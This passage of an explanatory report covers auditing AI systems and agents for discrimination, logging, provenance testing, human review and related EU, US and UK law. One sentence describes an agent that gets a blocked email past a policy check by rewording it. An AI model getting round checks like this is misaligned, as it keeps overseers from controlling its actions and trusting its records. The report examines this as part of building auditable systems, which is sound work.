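*r* is the share of a group that chooses a given action, so the DPD for the rash is 0.90 − 0, or 0.90. Because the DPD is a difference, not a ratio, it can look harmless when an action is rare. If a recruiting agent messages 4% of men and 2% of women, the DPD is only 0.02, but the impact ratio is 0.50.

Chance alone also produces a larger DPD when there are more groups, because more groups give more opportunities for an unusually high or low rate. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *AgentFairBench* after mistaking it for bias in an early draft. With normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is on average 2.25 times the gap between two. If each group has 20 personas and every persona has a 50% chance of choosing an action, the average DPD is about 0.13 with two groups and 0.28 with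 six, even without bias.

Alexander and colleagues allowed for this with a parametric bootstrap. They assumed every group had the same underlying rate, simulated choices for each group at that rate, and calculated the DPD. Repeating this many times shows how large a gap chance alone tends to produce. They kept a case if fewer than 5% of the simulated gaps were as large as the real one.

The researchers ended up with 506 cases, covering all 17 of the survey's main categories. This number doesn't estimate how common bias is, because they were searching for it. If a scenario showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 could try again with the previous result as feedback, up to three attempts in all. If no real differences existed, three attempts at a 5% threshold would give each pairing a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, which would affect about 115 of the 804 pairings. Chance could account for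 a fair number of the 506 cases, but not for most of them.

Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. In 20 cases that offered a choice between a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Non-binary personas tended to choose privacy, and very conservative personas tended to choose paper. In almost half of all cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, although they were supposed to be different people.

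The researchers re-ran 306 cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups came out in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases, respectively, so the gaps are not specific to one company's model. But all three models used the same personas. If a description already suggested that its character distrusted apps, any competent model would probably have made that character call the clinic.

### Which cases people wanted reviewed

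An auditor who finds hundreds of gaps has to decide where to start. Alexander and colleagues showed pairs of cases to 500 US adults and asked which should have priority for review. They used the 8,010 choices to rank the 306 cases with a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each case a strength that best fits how often people picked it over others.

A scenario about a job interview ranked first. Two other applicants are chatting in the waiting room, and the new arrival can join them or sit apart. None of the white or Asian personas joined in, but 65% of the Pacific Islander personas did. The rash scenario ranked 12th, and a scenario about whether to read a child an extra page at bedtime ranked last.

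People gave higher priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases in which a whole group acted alike. The size of the gap affected priority only for political ideology. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, which is a mild argument against limiting audits to a fixed list of sensitive sectors.

But the ranking is a weak guide to harm. When people saw the same pair more than once across the study, their choices agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They also excused stereotypes they believed. In one case, 80% of the female personas set off an outdoor siren when a stranger tried the door, compared with 15% of the male ones. One participant objected that this made women look scared of anyone at the door, while another thought it matched how a woman would act. Gender cases ranked lowest overall, even some with unanimous groups.

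### From playing a person to treating one

In these experiments the model pretends to be a member of a group, which is a different task from dealing with the group's members, as a hiring agent does. A difference in behaviour between personas shows that the model associates a group with a certain behaviour. For that association to affect a real person, the agent would have to infer the person's group, assume the person has the group's supposed preferences, and act on that assumption.

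That is plausible for personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which use what they remember about their users to run errands. Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent might phone a clinic for a Native American user instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. Each choice looks minor, but the user has fewer records to support a later refund request or complaint. They didn't test whether any deployed agent does this in their experiments.

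AgentFairBench tested treatment more directly and found much less. Morla and colleagues gave four models invented profiles under names suggesting different races and genders, and asked for decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason first, simulate a panel, or say whether it wanted more information. Across 7,909 decisions, only four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a significant group difference. All four were in hiring, and in each, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The more elaborate prompts did not consistently widen the gaps.

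The models also asked for more information about some groups than others, but the differences were no larger than chance would produce. In hiring, the main model asked for more information on 16.7% of profiles with Black women's names and 10% of those with white men's names.

The results of the atlas and AgentFairBench are compatible. The atlas kept only the cases with gaps and explicitly told the model which group to portray. AgentFairBench used at most 24 profiles per task, so it could have missed small effects, and despite its name, each decision was a single reply with no tools. Still, the difference in results is a good reason not to treat a persona gap of 0.90 as a prediction of how an agent will treat applicants.

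### Agents that buy, negotiate and recruit

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by giving agents tools and a user's private information. Its 32 invented users, all called Alex, differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each Alex made the same kind of request, such as a flight to Chicago for a meeting, and the agent chose from the same 200 options. The researchers compared the average price of the options the agent recommended to wealthy and poor users.

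Eight of 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to poor ones. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. Richer people may well want better seats, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the agent served anyone badly. But some gaps remained when the user asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while the difference for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 was about $20. A firm dollar limit nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models.

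The researchers also ran the agents without personal information as a baseline. For flights, access to private information raised the recommended price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. Comparing only the two groups would have shown the total difference between them but not how much each group's price had changed. An employer using a recruiting agent could run the same test by repeating a search with names and photographs removed.

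Hiding information from the agents narrowed the gap only for some kinds of information. Blocking financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking job details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Agents that could read only the user's emails often worked out the user's wealth from them. Wealth is not usually a protected characteristic, the users were fictional, and the agents recommended options without buying them. The experiment is still a good template for testing for race or sex discrimination, because it measures the consequences in money and lets the agent find the attribute on its own.

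There is less evidence on negotiation. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) asked models what salary a job candidate should aim for. Stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended figure by $2,408 on average. In a second study of 80,000 queries, all four models recommended higher salaries to candidates with male names. The models were giving advice, but an agent negotiating for a candidate might well open with the same figure.

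In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling real belongings on behalf of employees at the company's San Francisco office, with no person approving the deals. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly assigned some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The people with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice.

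These gaps are between models, not groups of people, but they show how a disparity between groups could arise even if no agent reacted to anyone's race or sex. If one group can more often afford the better agent, it will get better terms, and an audit of either agent alone would find no discrimination.

The evidence on recruiting still comes from simulated screening like Gao and Jiang's. Nobody appears to have published a comparison by group of whom a deployed recruiting agent contacts, how fast it contacts them and what it offers.

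### Testing the attribute the agent inferred

An agent may act on a guess about someone's group, and the guess may be wrong. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that services loans. It drafts reminders and proposes actions against borrowers, such as freezing an account. The lender has no record of borrowers' sex, but the agent guesses it from their names while writing the reminders.

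The data are a log of 6,000 accounts, simulated for the book to test whether an audit could find a bias against borrowers whom the agent took for women. That bias was deliberately built into the log, so the results are not evidence that any real agent behaves this way.

The agent labelled accounts as female or male with 85% accuracy. It proposed adverse actions for 36.9% of the accounts it labelled female and 31.2% of those it labelled male. Because the two groups might differ in how likely they are to miss payments, the audit sorted the accounts into ten bands by risk and compared the groups within each band. At equal risk, the agent proposed adverse actions 6.0 percentage points more often for accounts it labelled female. A regression estimated the strength of the planted bias as 0.36, compared with a true value of 0.35.

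An audit based on the borrowers' true sex would have found a smaller gap. If the agent acts only on its guess, and is right with probability *a* for both sexes, the gap by true sex is the gap by inferred sex multiplied by (2*a* − 1). A 6-point gap shrinks to 4.2 points at 85% accuracy and to 1.2 points at 60%, which an auditor could easily miss. If the agent guessed at random, the gap by true sex would vanish, although the agent would still give worse treatment to everyone it took for a woman.

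An audit based on true sex would also miss men whom the agent mistook for women. These men may have a legal claim, since Darapaneni and colleagues note that the UK's Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination based on a characteristic someone is wrongly thought to have. Of the 902 borrowers the agent mislabelled, 314 received an adverse action. Most of the 314 would have received one anyway because of their risk. If half of the mislabelled borrowers were men, a 6-percentage-point effect means about 27 extra adverse actions against them.

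Auditors should also compare outcomes by people's true attributes. An agent can disadvantage women without guessing anyone's sex, for example by reacting harshly to a pause in repayments during maternity leave. Only a comparison by true sex would reveal that. This comparison requires data that many organisations don't hold and sometimes have good reasons not to collect.

The inferred attribute is hard to obtain for a different reason. The simulation's log had a column for it, but with a real agent, an auditor would have to look for it in the reasoning text or in messages that begin "Dear Mrs". A model can also act on a characteristic it never mentions, so an agent may discriminate by sex even if its log never refers to sex. To check for this, the auditor can swap the names on test accounts, as in a paired-profile test, and see whether the proposed actions change. For accounts the agent has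 already handled, the auditor has only what the agent's designers chose to record.

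## Logs and traces as the new audit record

When a system produces no score, an auditor can examine the process that led to the outcome. This means reviewing the prompt, drafts and human edits behind a written judgment, or the trace of an agent's actions. Software can record all of this automatically, unlike a hiring manager, but even a long log can omit a fact that an applicant needs.

### One rejection, written out

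Suppose the payroll clerk complains about her rejection and the employer's agent kept a full trace. The entries that concern her might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Model version 4.2, randomness set to 0.7 | Which system made the choices? |
| Monday 09:00 | Manager's instruction: "Fill the payroll job by Friday." The attached job description doesn't mention a certificate | Did a person ask for this criterion? |
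| Monday 09:00 | Permissions: search profiles, send messages, close files | Could the agent properly take these actions? |
| Monday 09:01 | Retrieved document: a note from last year's search for a payroll manager, "certified only" | Where might the criterion have come from? |
| Monday 09:02 | Tool call: search 900 profiles for "payroll" and "certified". The log lists the 210 results, and the clerk isn't among them | Which step eliminated her? |
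| Thursday 16:10 | Draft rejection: "This job requires a bookkeeping certificate." | What reason did the model give? |
| Thursday 16:25 | Edit by an HR assistant: "We had many strong applicants." | Did a person change the reason? |
| Friday 17:00 | Outcome: rejection sent, file closed | When did the employer tell her? |

The clerk received only the final version of the email. The trace shows that she lost her chance on Monday because of a search term the manager never gave, and that someone later deleted the only sentence that would have told her.

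The log would have been much less useful if the agent had recorded only "210 results" without listing them. The auditor couldn't have told whether the clerk was among them, and repeating the search a month later would have covered a different set of profiles. The trace might also include the model's reasoning text, but that text may not identify what actually drove the search.

The record for a written judgment is shorter. It needs to include the résumé as the model received it, the prompt and settings, each draft, the version the manager read, and her decision. If the summary gave the clerk four years of experience instead of 14, an auditor could then see whether the error arose when software read the file or when the model wrote the summary.

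### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence, so an employer can pay for an audit and learn nothing if its agent didn't leave enough.

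The researchers propose an Auditability Card, a short form on which the makers of an agent would answer six questions. The payroll employer's card might read:

| Question | Answer for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does it record? | Searches, messages and closed files, with search terms and results |
| Which phases does it cover? | Completed steps and human edits, but no failed attempts |
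| Which rules can software check from the record? | "Open every applicant's profile before rejecting them", but not "use only criteria relevant to the job" |
| Whom can it identify as responsible? | The agent and the manager who started it, but not whoever wrote the old note |
| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The employer has no other way to reconstruct events |

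A log that records only completed actions can hide problems in how an agent carried them out. Nian and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the check.

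Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if checking it requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains. Suppose the employer requires search criteria to come from the job description. If the agent never records where a criterion came from, an auditor can't check the rule, however many entries there are.

The evidence that agents fall short of auditing requirements is indirect. The researchers scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the model. A project could fix all of these security flaws and still keep poor logs. The researchers treat the flaws as a sign that agents are unlikely to meet auditing's more demanding requirements, which is plausible but unproven.

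They make a stronger case that better logging is practical. They used a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the organisation's rules, and writes a signed record before the call goes ahead. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it recorded only the agent that made a call, not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

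The researchers also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Their method slightly changes each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, its accuracy was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. An employer could hardly assign blame with accuracy that low, and the method doesn't work on text that agents wrote before it was installed.

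All this evidence comes from the team's own tools, and nobody has yet used them together to audit a deployed agent from start to finish. Nian and colleagues list six open problems:

- predicting gaps in a record from an agent's code
- deciding what information an add-on tool must carry about its origin
- tracing responsibility through a chain of agents
- checking rules that depend on meaning
- recovering evidence that someone has deliberately damaged
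- combining partial logs held by different companies

The fourth is the most serious for hiring, because "relevant to the job" depends on meaning.

### Testing which source drove an action

The clerk's trace shows that the agent retrieved last year's note a minute before it searched for "certified". The note may have led the agent to add the word, but the agent might have added it anyway.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to test this. It starts from the idea that a source can be relevant to a task without having the authority to settle it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice. The agent's context contains Alice's address from a trusted directory, an old address from its memory, and an outsider's note naming somebody else. Even if the agent picks the right address, the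 other two sources may have affected how close it came to picking the wrong one.

The researchers built 450 tasks, each with eight pieces of context, and examined three choices per task, 1,350 in total: which tool to use and two of the details to give it. For each choice, they labelled a piece of context valid if it was authorised and supported the correct choice, and invalid if it was unauthorised and supported a different one. Most of the rest was neutral. An old address, for example, can be neutral for the decision to send an email but invalid for the choice of recipient.

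The first test added one statement to the context and changed only its label, from a trusted current record to an untrusted external source. Across five open-weight models, changing the label altered the action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the correct choice and 1.7% when it supported that choice. The models' actions therefore depended somewhat on the statement's authority, and marking a conflicting statement as untrusted corrected more errors than it caused. But untrusted statements still influenced the models, which chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases without the added statement and 9.5% with an untrusted conflicting one.

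In the second test, the researchers removed one valid piece of context, then removed all the invalid context as well. In one task, a traveller had just asked for two bags, but an old preference was for four. Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the current request, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference too, it chose two again. This pattern of right, wrong, right appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons.

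These rates don't show how often real agents act on the wrong source, because the researchers deliberately put conflicting information into every task. The contexts were also much shorter than a working agent's, and the sources differed only in a written label. The labels were debatable too, since three outside annotators agreed on the exact label only 67% of the time, although they agreed 85% of the time on whether a piece of context was invalid.

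The payroll employer can still use the design. It can't rerun the whole week, but it can restore the context the agent had at 09:02 on Monday and repeat that one step. If the agent includes "certified" in 17 of 20 runs with the note and 2 of 20 without it, the note was very probably the cause. To run this test, the employer needs the full text of the context and access to the same model version, so a version number alone is of little use once the vendor has retired the model.

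The employer would also have to decide in advance which sources may set hiring criteria. Giving the models such a rule reduced errors caused by untrusted conflicting statements from 14.9% to 9.5% overall. The improvement ranged from 18 points for a Mistral model to none for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### What the EU and Colorado require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one doesn't yet apply to recruitment. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

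This should preserve at least an outline of an agent's trace, since a search or a message is plainly an event. Whether it preserves a written judgment is less clear, because an entry such as "summary generated for applicant 412 at 10:04" records the event but not the summary's text. A regulator could reasonably object that nobody can monitor a summariser without reading what it writes, but the article doesn't settle the point.

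Technical standards may settle the question, but the relevant drafts on logging were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that saves a note while filling one vacancy and applies it to the next a year later could easily drift in this way.

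Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. An applicant who first suspects a pattern after a year of rejections may find that the early logs have been deleted.

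The Colorado General Assembly's act requires a deployer to keep, for at least three years after a decision, records "reasonably necessary" to demonstrate compliance. These may include version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce risk, but the act doesn't mention prompts, outputs or traces.

An applicant could argue that outputs are necessary records because, without them, an employer would struggle to prove that it had offered a proper human review. But the employer might rely on the reviewer's training certificate and a signed form instead. It would also have to keep proof of the notices it sent the clerk, but those don't record what the agent did. The safest reading is that Colorado's law requires the employer to keep the version number, while it is open to argument whether the employer must keep any other record of the agent's actions.

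### AI-written police reports

There is already a dispute over missing drafts of police reports. Axon sells Draft One, a program that turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The report can affect whether prosecutors charge someone, so it matters whether a damaging sentence came from the officer or the software.

EFF (2025), a digital rights group, found that Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, didn't keep its original draft after the officer pasted the text into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was by design because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed an acknowledgement, but not what Draft One or the officer had written.

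Some police departments couldn't list their AI-drafted reports. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports weren't searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 from about four months only because it required officers to include a disclosure that named the product.

Another Axon manager argued that police don't have to save every draft an officer types in a word processor. EFF replied that Draft One involves two authors, the software and the officer. EFF campaigns against these products, but it has the better argument here. An officer's discarded drafts are all the officer's own work, but the software's draft is the only direct evidence of how accurate the software was.

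Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, added by SB 524, now requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the AI used. The official report must name the AI program but need not give its version. EFF supported the law because it would let judges and defence lawyers compare the first draft with the final report.

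An earlier version of the bill (California Legislature, 2025) would have required a record of every change to the AI's text and who made it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) notes that the Assembly narrowed this audit trail. The final law requires records of the start and end of the writing process, but not of the steps between them.

Axon has since added an option to keep original drafts, according to its *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The option is off by default and saves only the unedited draft. An administrator can also set the software to delete drafts along with the footage, which would break California's rule if the agency kept the report longer than the footage. In the guide, Axon warns agencies in that position not to use this setting.

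Before Draft One writes its first draft, officers can now type or dictate extra details for it to include, but the software doesn't store what they enter. Suppose an officer types that the suspect "made a threatening gesture", and that phrase appears in the AI's draft. A defence lawyer who compared the draft with the final report would conclude that the software had written the phrase. The audit trail would show that the officer had supplied something, and the lawyer could check the footage, but neither would show what the officer had typed.

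The laws therefore preserve quite different parts of the record:

| Law | Text | Steps | Version number | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Relevant events, in unspecified detail | Unclear | Six months |
| Colorado | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Given as an example | Three years |
| California police reports | First draft and final report | User and footage | Not required | As long as the report |

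None of them clearly requires the full context that the test by Liao and colleagues would need.

### Reading the logs

Even a complete trace may be too long for anyone to read, and an employer that fills hundreds of jobs will have hundreds of traces. Software can check simple rules across all of them, such as whether the agent opened every applicant's profile before rejecting them. For anything that requires judgment, an auditor can read a random sample. If an unauthorised criterion affects 1% of rejections, a sample of 300 rejections has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Reading the sample would take 50 hours at ten minutes per rejection.

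The auditor should draw the sample from everyone rejected, including people whose profiles the agent never opened. A sample of only the people the agent assessed would have missed the clerk.

A trace alone also can't show whether the agent treated groups differently, because the word "certified" could exclude more women than men even if every trace looked identical.

### Preventing changes to the logs

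The organisation that holds a trace is usually the one with the most to lose from it. Nian and colleagues grade protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

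These protections are weaker if the employer controls both the log and the signing key. It could delete the old note from the clerk's trace, recompute all the later hashes and sign the new version. A simple remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor could then detect changes to earlier entries without seeing any applicant's data. None of these measures helps if the agent never recorded the note.

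### Privacy and access

A full trace of a hiring process contains résumés, private messages and perhaps an applicant's explanation of a medical absence. Keeping all of it for years conflicts with the data protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but they admit they haven't established which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

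The employer can store the personal documents separately and put only their hashes in the log. It can then delete a résumé without breaking the chain. But after that nobody can repeat the step that used the résumé, so the employer would have to keep the documents at least until the deadline for complaints had passed.

Outside auditors also need a right to see the record, and the deployer itself may not have full access. When a journalist asked the police department in Frederick, Colorado, for its Draft One reports, the department struggled to find them. Axon, the vendor, told the department that the software had no filter for them, then exported the list from its internal tracking. An employer that rents a hiring agent could have the same problem unless its contract gives it and its auditors access to the vendor's logs.

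The AI Act allows national authorities to request logs from providers. Under Colorado's act, a rejected applicant can request some information but not the trace, and the deployer can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her it is doing so.

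## Human review and limits on use

Group tests, explanations and logs all require somebody to measure or reconstruct what a system did. A law can instead require a person to review the outcome, or bar the system from some decisions. Both remedies apply to prose and actions as easily as to scores. But a reviewer may just agree with a well-written paragraph, and a ban also means losing the benefits of anything the system did well.

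### What Colorado expects of a reviewer

After an adverse decision that a covered system materially influenced, Colorado's new act lets the person ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The Colorado General Assembly defined this as review by someone the deployer designates who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
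- has training in conducting the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it

The definition doesn't require independence, so the manager who rejected the payroll clerk could also review the rejection.

Suppose the clerk asks for a review. In one version of her case, a model wrote a fluent two-page assessment that advised against an interview. In another, the hiring agent left her out of its search, and the reviewer starts with only the shortlist and the rejection email. The conditions apply quite differently:

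| Condition | Two-page assessment | End of an agent's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can offer an interview | The reviewer can reopen her file, but the job may be gone |
| Primary evidence | Her résumé and cover letter | Her application and the record of the search |
| Training | Checking claims and looking for omissions | Reading a trace |
| No defaulting | Hard to verify, because the assessment may be right | No opinion of her to follow, only her absence from the list |
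| Principal factors | Uncertain unless someone tests the model | The search terms, if the agent recorded them |

The principal factors may be easier to find when reviewing an agent's action than a written judgment. If the agent's trace includes the search for "certified", the reviewer can see that this search eliminated the clerk, though not why the agent chose the word. The reviewer of a written judgment has only the reasons the model wrote, which may leave out factors that changed its output. If the act requires the real factors, the employer may have to test the model on that case before a review can count as meaningful. Employers will probably argue that the model's stated reasons are enough.

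The primary evidence is easy to obtain in the first case, but the order of reading matters. A reviewer who starts with the assessment will look for the missing certificate and the short jobs, and find that both criticisms are true. She may never notice that the clerk halved payroll errors. The employer could have her read the résumé and write down a provisional view before she opens the assessment. Recording how often the assessment changed her mind, and in which direction, would also give the employer some evidence about whether she defaults to it.

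To review the agent's decision about the clerk, a reviewer has to compare her application with the job description and with the applications of people who got further. A reviewer can easily check only the shortlist by mistake, but even if all eight people on it are excellent candidates, that doesn't show whether she should have been among them.

### How much review is "commercially reasonable"

The act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 250 hours of reviewers' time a year. That seems affordable for an employer of that size.

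An employer might instead compare the cost of the review with the cost of the original decision. If a model assesses an applicant for a few cents, a $20 review would seem disproportionate. On that reading, the right would be weakest where employers had automated the most. It would be fairer to compare the review with the cost of having a person make the decision, since that is roughly what the employer saved. The attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027 and could use them to settle the question.

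The review also comes late and only on request. The act doesn't require the employer to hold the job open, and an applicant who misses the notice won't know to ask for a review. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are largely exempt, except for decisions about employment. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms are treated as complying with the act in their insurance business.

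### California's rule on firing and discipline

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, which appears on GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision before acting on it. If that person can't, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

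PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) reports that a manager must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The signed text is weaker because it lets the reviewer use either other evidence or the same data the system used. An earlier version was stricter and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis.

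Suppose a Californian employer hires the payroll clerk, and a year later a model writes that she "repeatedly submitted payroll late" and recommends firing her. The reviewer finds 11 late submissions in the system's data and corroborates the claim. But emails outside the system show that another department sent her the timesheets late every time. A reviewer who read those emails would have to call the output misleading, but the law allows the reviewer to check only the system's data.

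Still, "incomplete" and "misleading" are useful for prose because they can apply to a paragraph in which every sentence is true. The law also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used a system to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer can hardly measure how much weight a manager gave a paragraph, and that uncertainty now hurts the employer instead of the employee. However, the burden-of-proof clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision," while the rest of the law refers to discipline or termination. An employer might argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires someone, although firing for misconduct is surely a form of discipline.

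As in New York City, a system is covered only if it issues "simplified output", such as a recommendation. A model that recommends firing an employee is covered, but one that only summarises a year of her emails may not be. Once a system is covered, its "output" includes any information it generates, so an employer whose system produces both a score and a paragraph can't exclude the paragraph.

The law gives job applicants no right to a review, and it lets a union contract waive its protections if the contract meets certain conditions. The successive official digests on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and dropped the rules on "deactivation", in which a platform cuts off a driver's account. They also removed workers' right to sue under the law. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.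 A large employer could easily treat that as a minor cost unless the authorities also seek damages or an injunction.

### A person decides, but on a text the model selected

The UK's Home Office decides asylum claims, and since April 2026 all its caseworkers have had a tool that summarises the transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* identifies the tool's model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that its AI tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

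The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers with and without the summaries. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases in 2024. The test group had 60 caseworkers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and the comparison group had 15 in each. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review transcripts, a 32% reduction, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

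Quality checkers then examined a sample of decisions from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions. But before caseworkers saw the summaries, technical specialists had read every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore can't show whether caseworkers would have caught the faulty summaries themselves.

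The evidence on overreliance is also weak. None of the 11 users the evaluators interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of what influenced them, as the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right were. Only 26 users answered a survey, and six of them (23%) weren't fully confident in the summaries.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists have since sampled 203 summaries from real use between April and July 2026, and 22% failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original sample. The specialists may have used a stricter standard than the pilot's, so these figures don't prove that the summaries have become worse. Even at 15%, about one summary in seven is unfit for use, and caseworkers now receive summaries without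 the pilot's screening.

The scoring rules also make some omissions easy to miss. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists separately score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score there doesn't fail the summary. A specialist could still fail a summary with a glaring gap by judging it not useful, but one that described a claimant's journey accurately and left out a single threat from the police might pass.

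*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that caseworkers don't have to check the summaries against the original material. Ministers reply that caseworkers still read every document. Both can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. The pilot's summaries also had no references to the transcript, which makes checking slower.

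Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes are reading time, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This is probably too strong. Someone returning to a case after several weeks may read the transcript faster because a summary has reminded them of the case, and users in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. But a one-third drop in reading time is a good reason to check what people skip.

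Claimants are best placed to review the summary because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office doesn't tell them about the summary or let them see it. According to Electronic Immigration Network, barristers advising Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, concluded that failing to inform claimants is likely to be unlawful. Showing each claimant the summary would take some time and require translation, but it would catch omissions that Home Office reviewers wouldn't know to look for.

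### Testing the reviewers

The number of flawed assessments that affect decisions depends on how often the model makes a serious error and how often reviewers miss it. If 15% of assessments contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those, 3% of cases go ahead with an uncorrected error. If reviewers catch only 40%, 9% do.

The Home Office could use the 45 summaries that failed its first check to measure how often caseworkers catch errors. With practice cases that don't affect real claims, it could give some caseworkers a flawed summary and the transcript, give others only the transcript, and ask both groups to list the facts that matter. If 90% of those with only the transcript found a fact missing from the summary and 80% of those with both did, the summary would be leading people to overlook it. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 200 responses per group.

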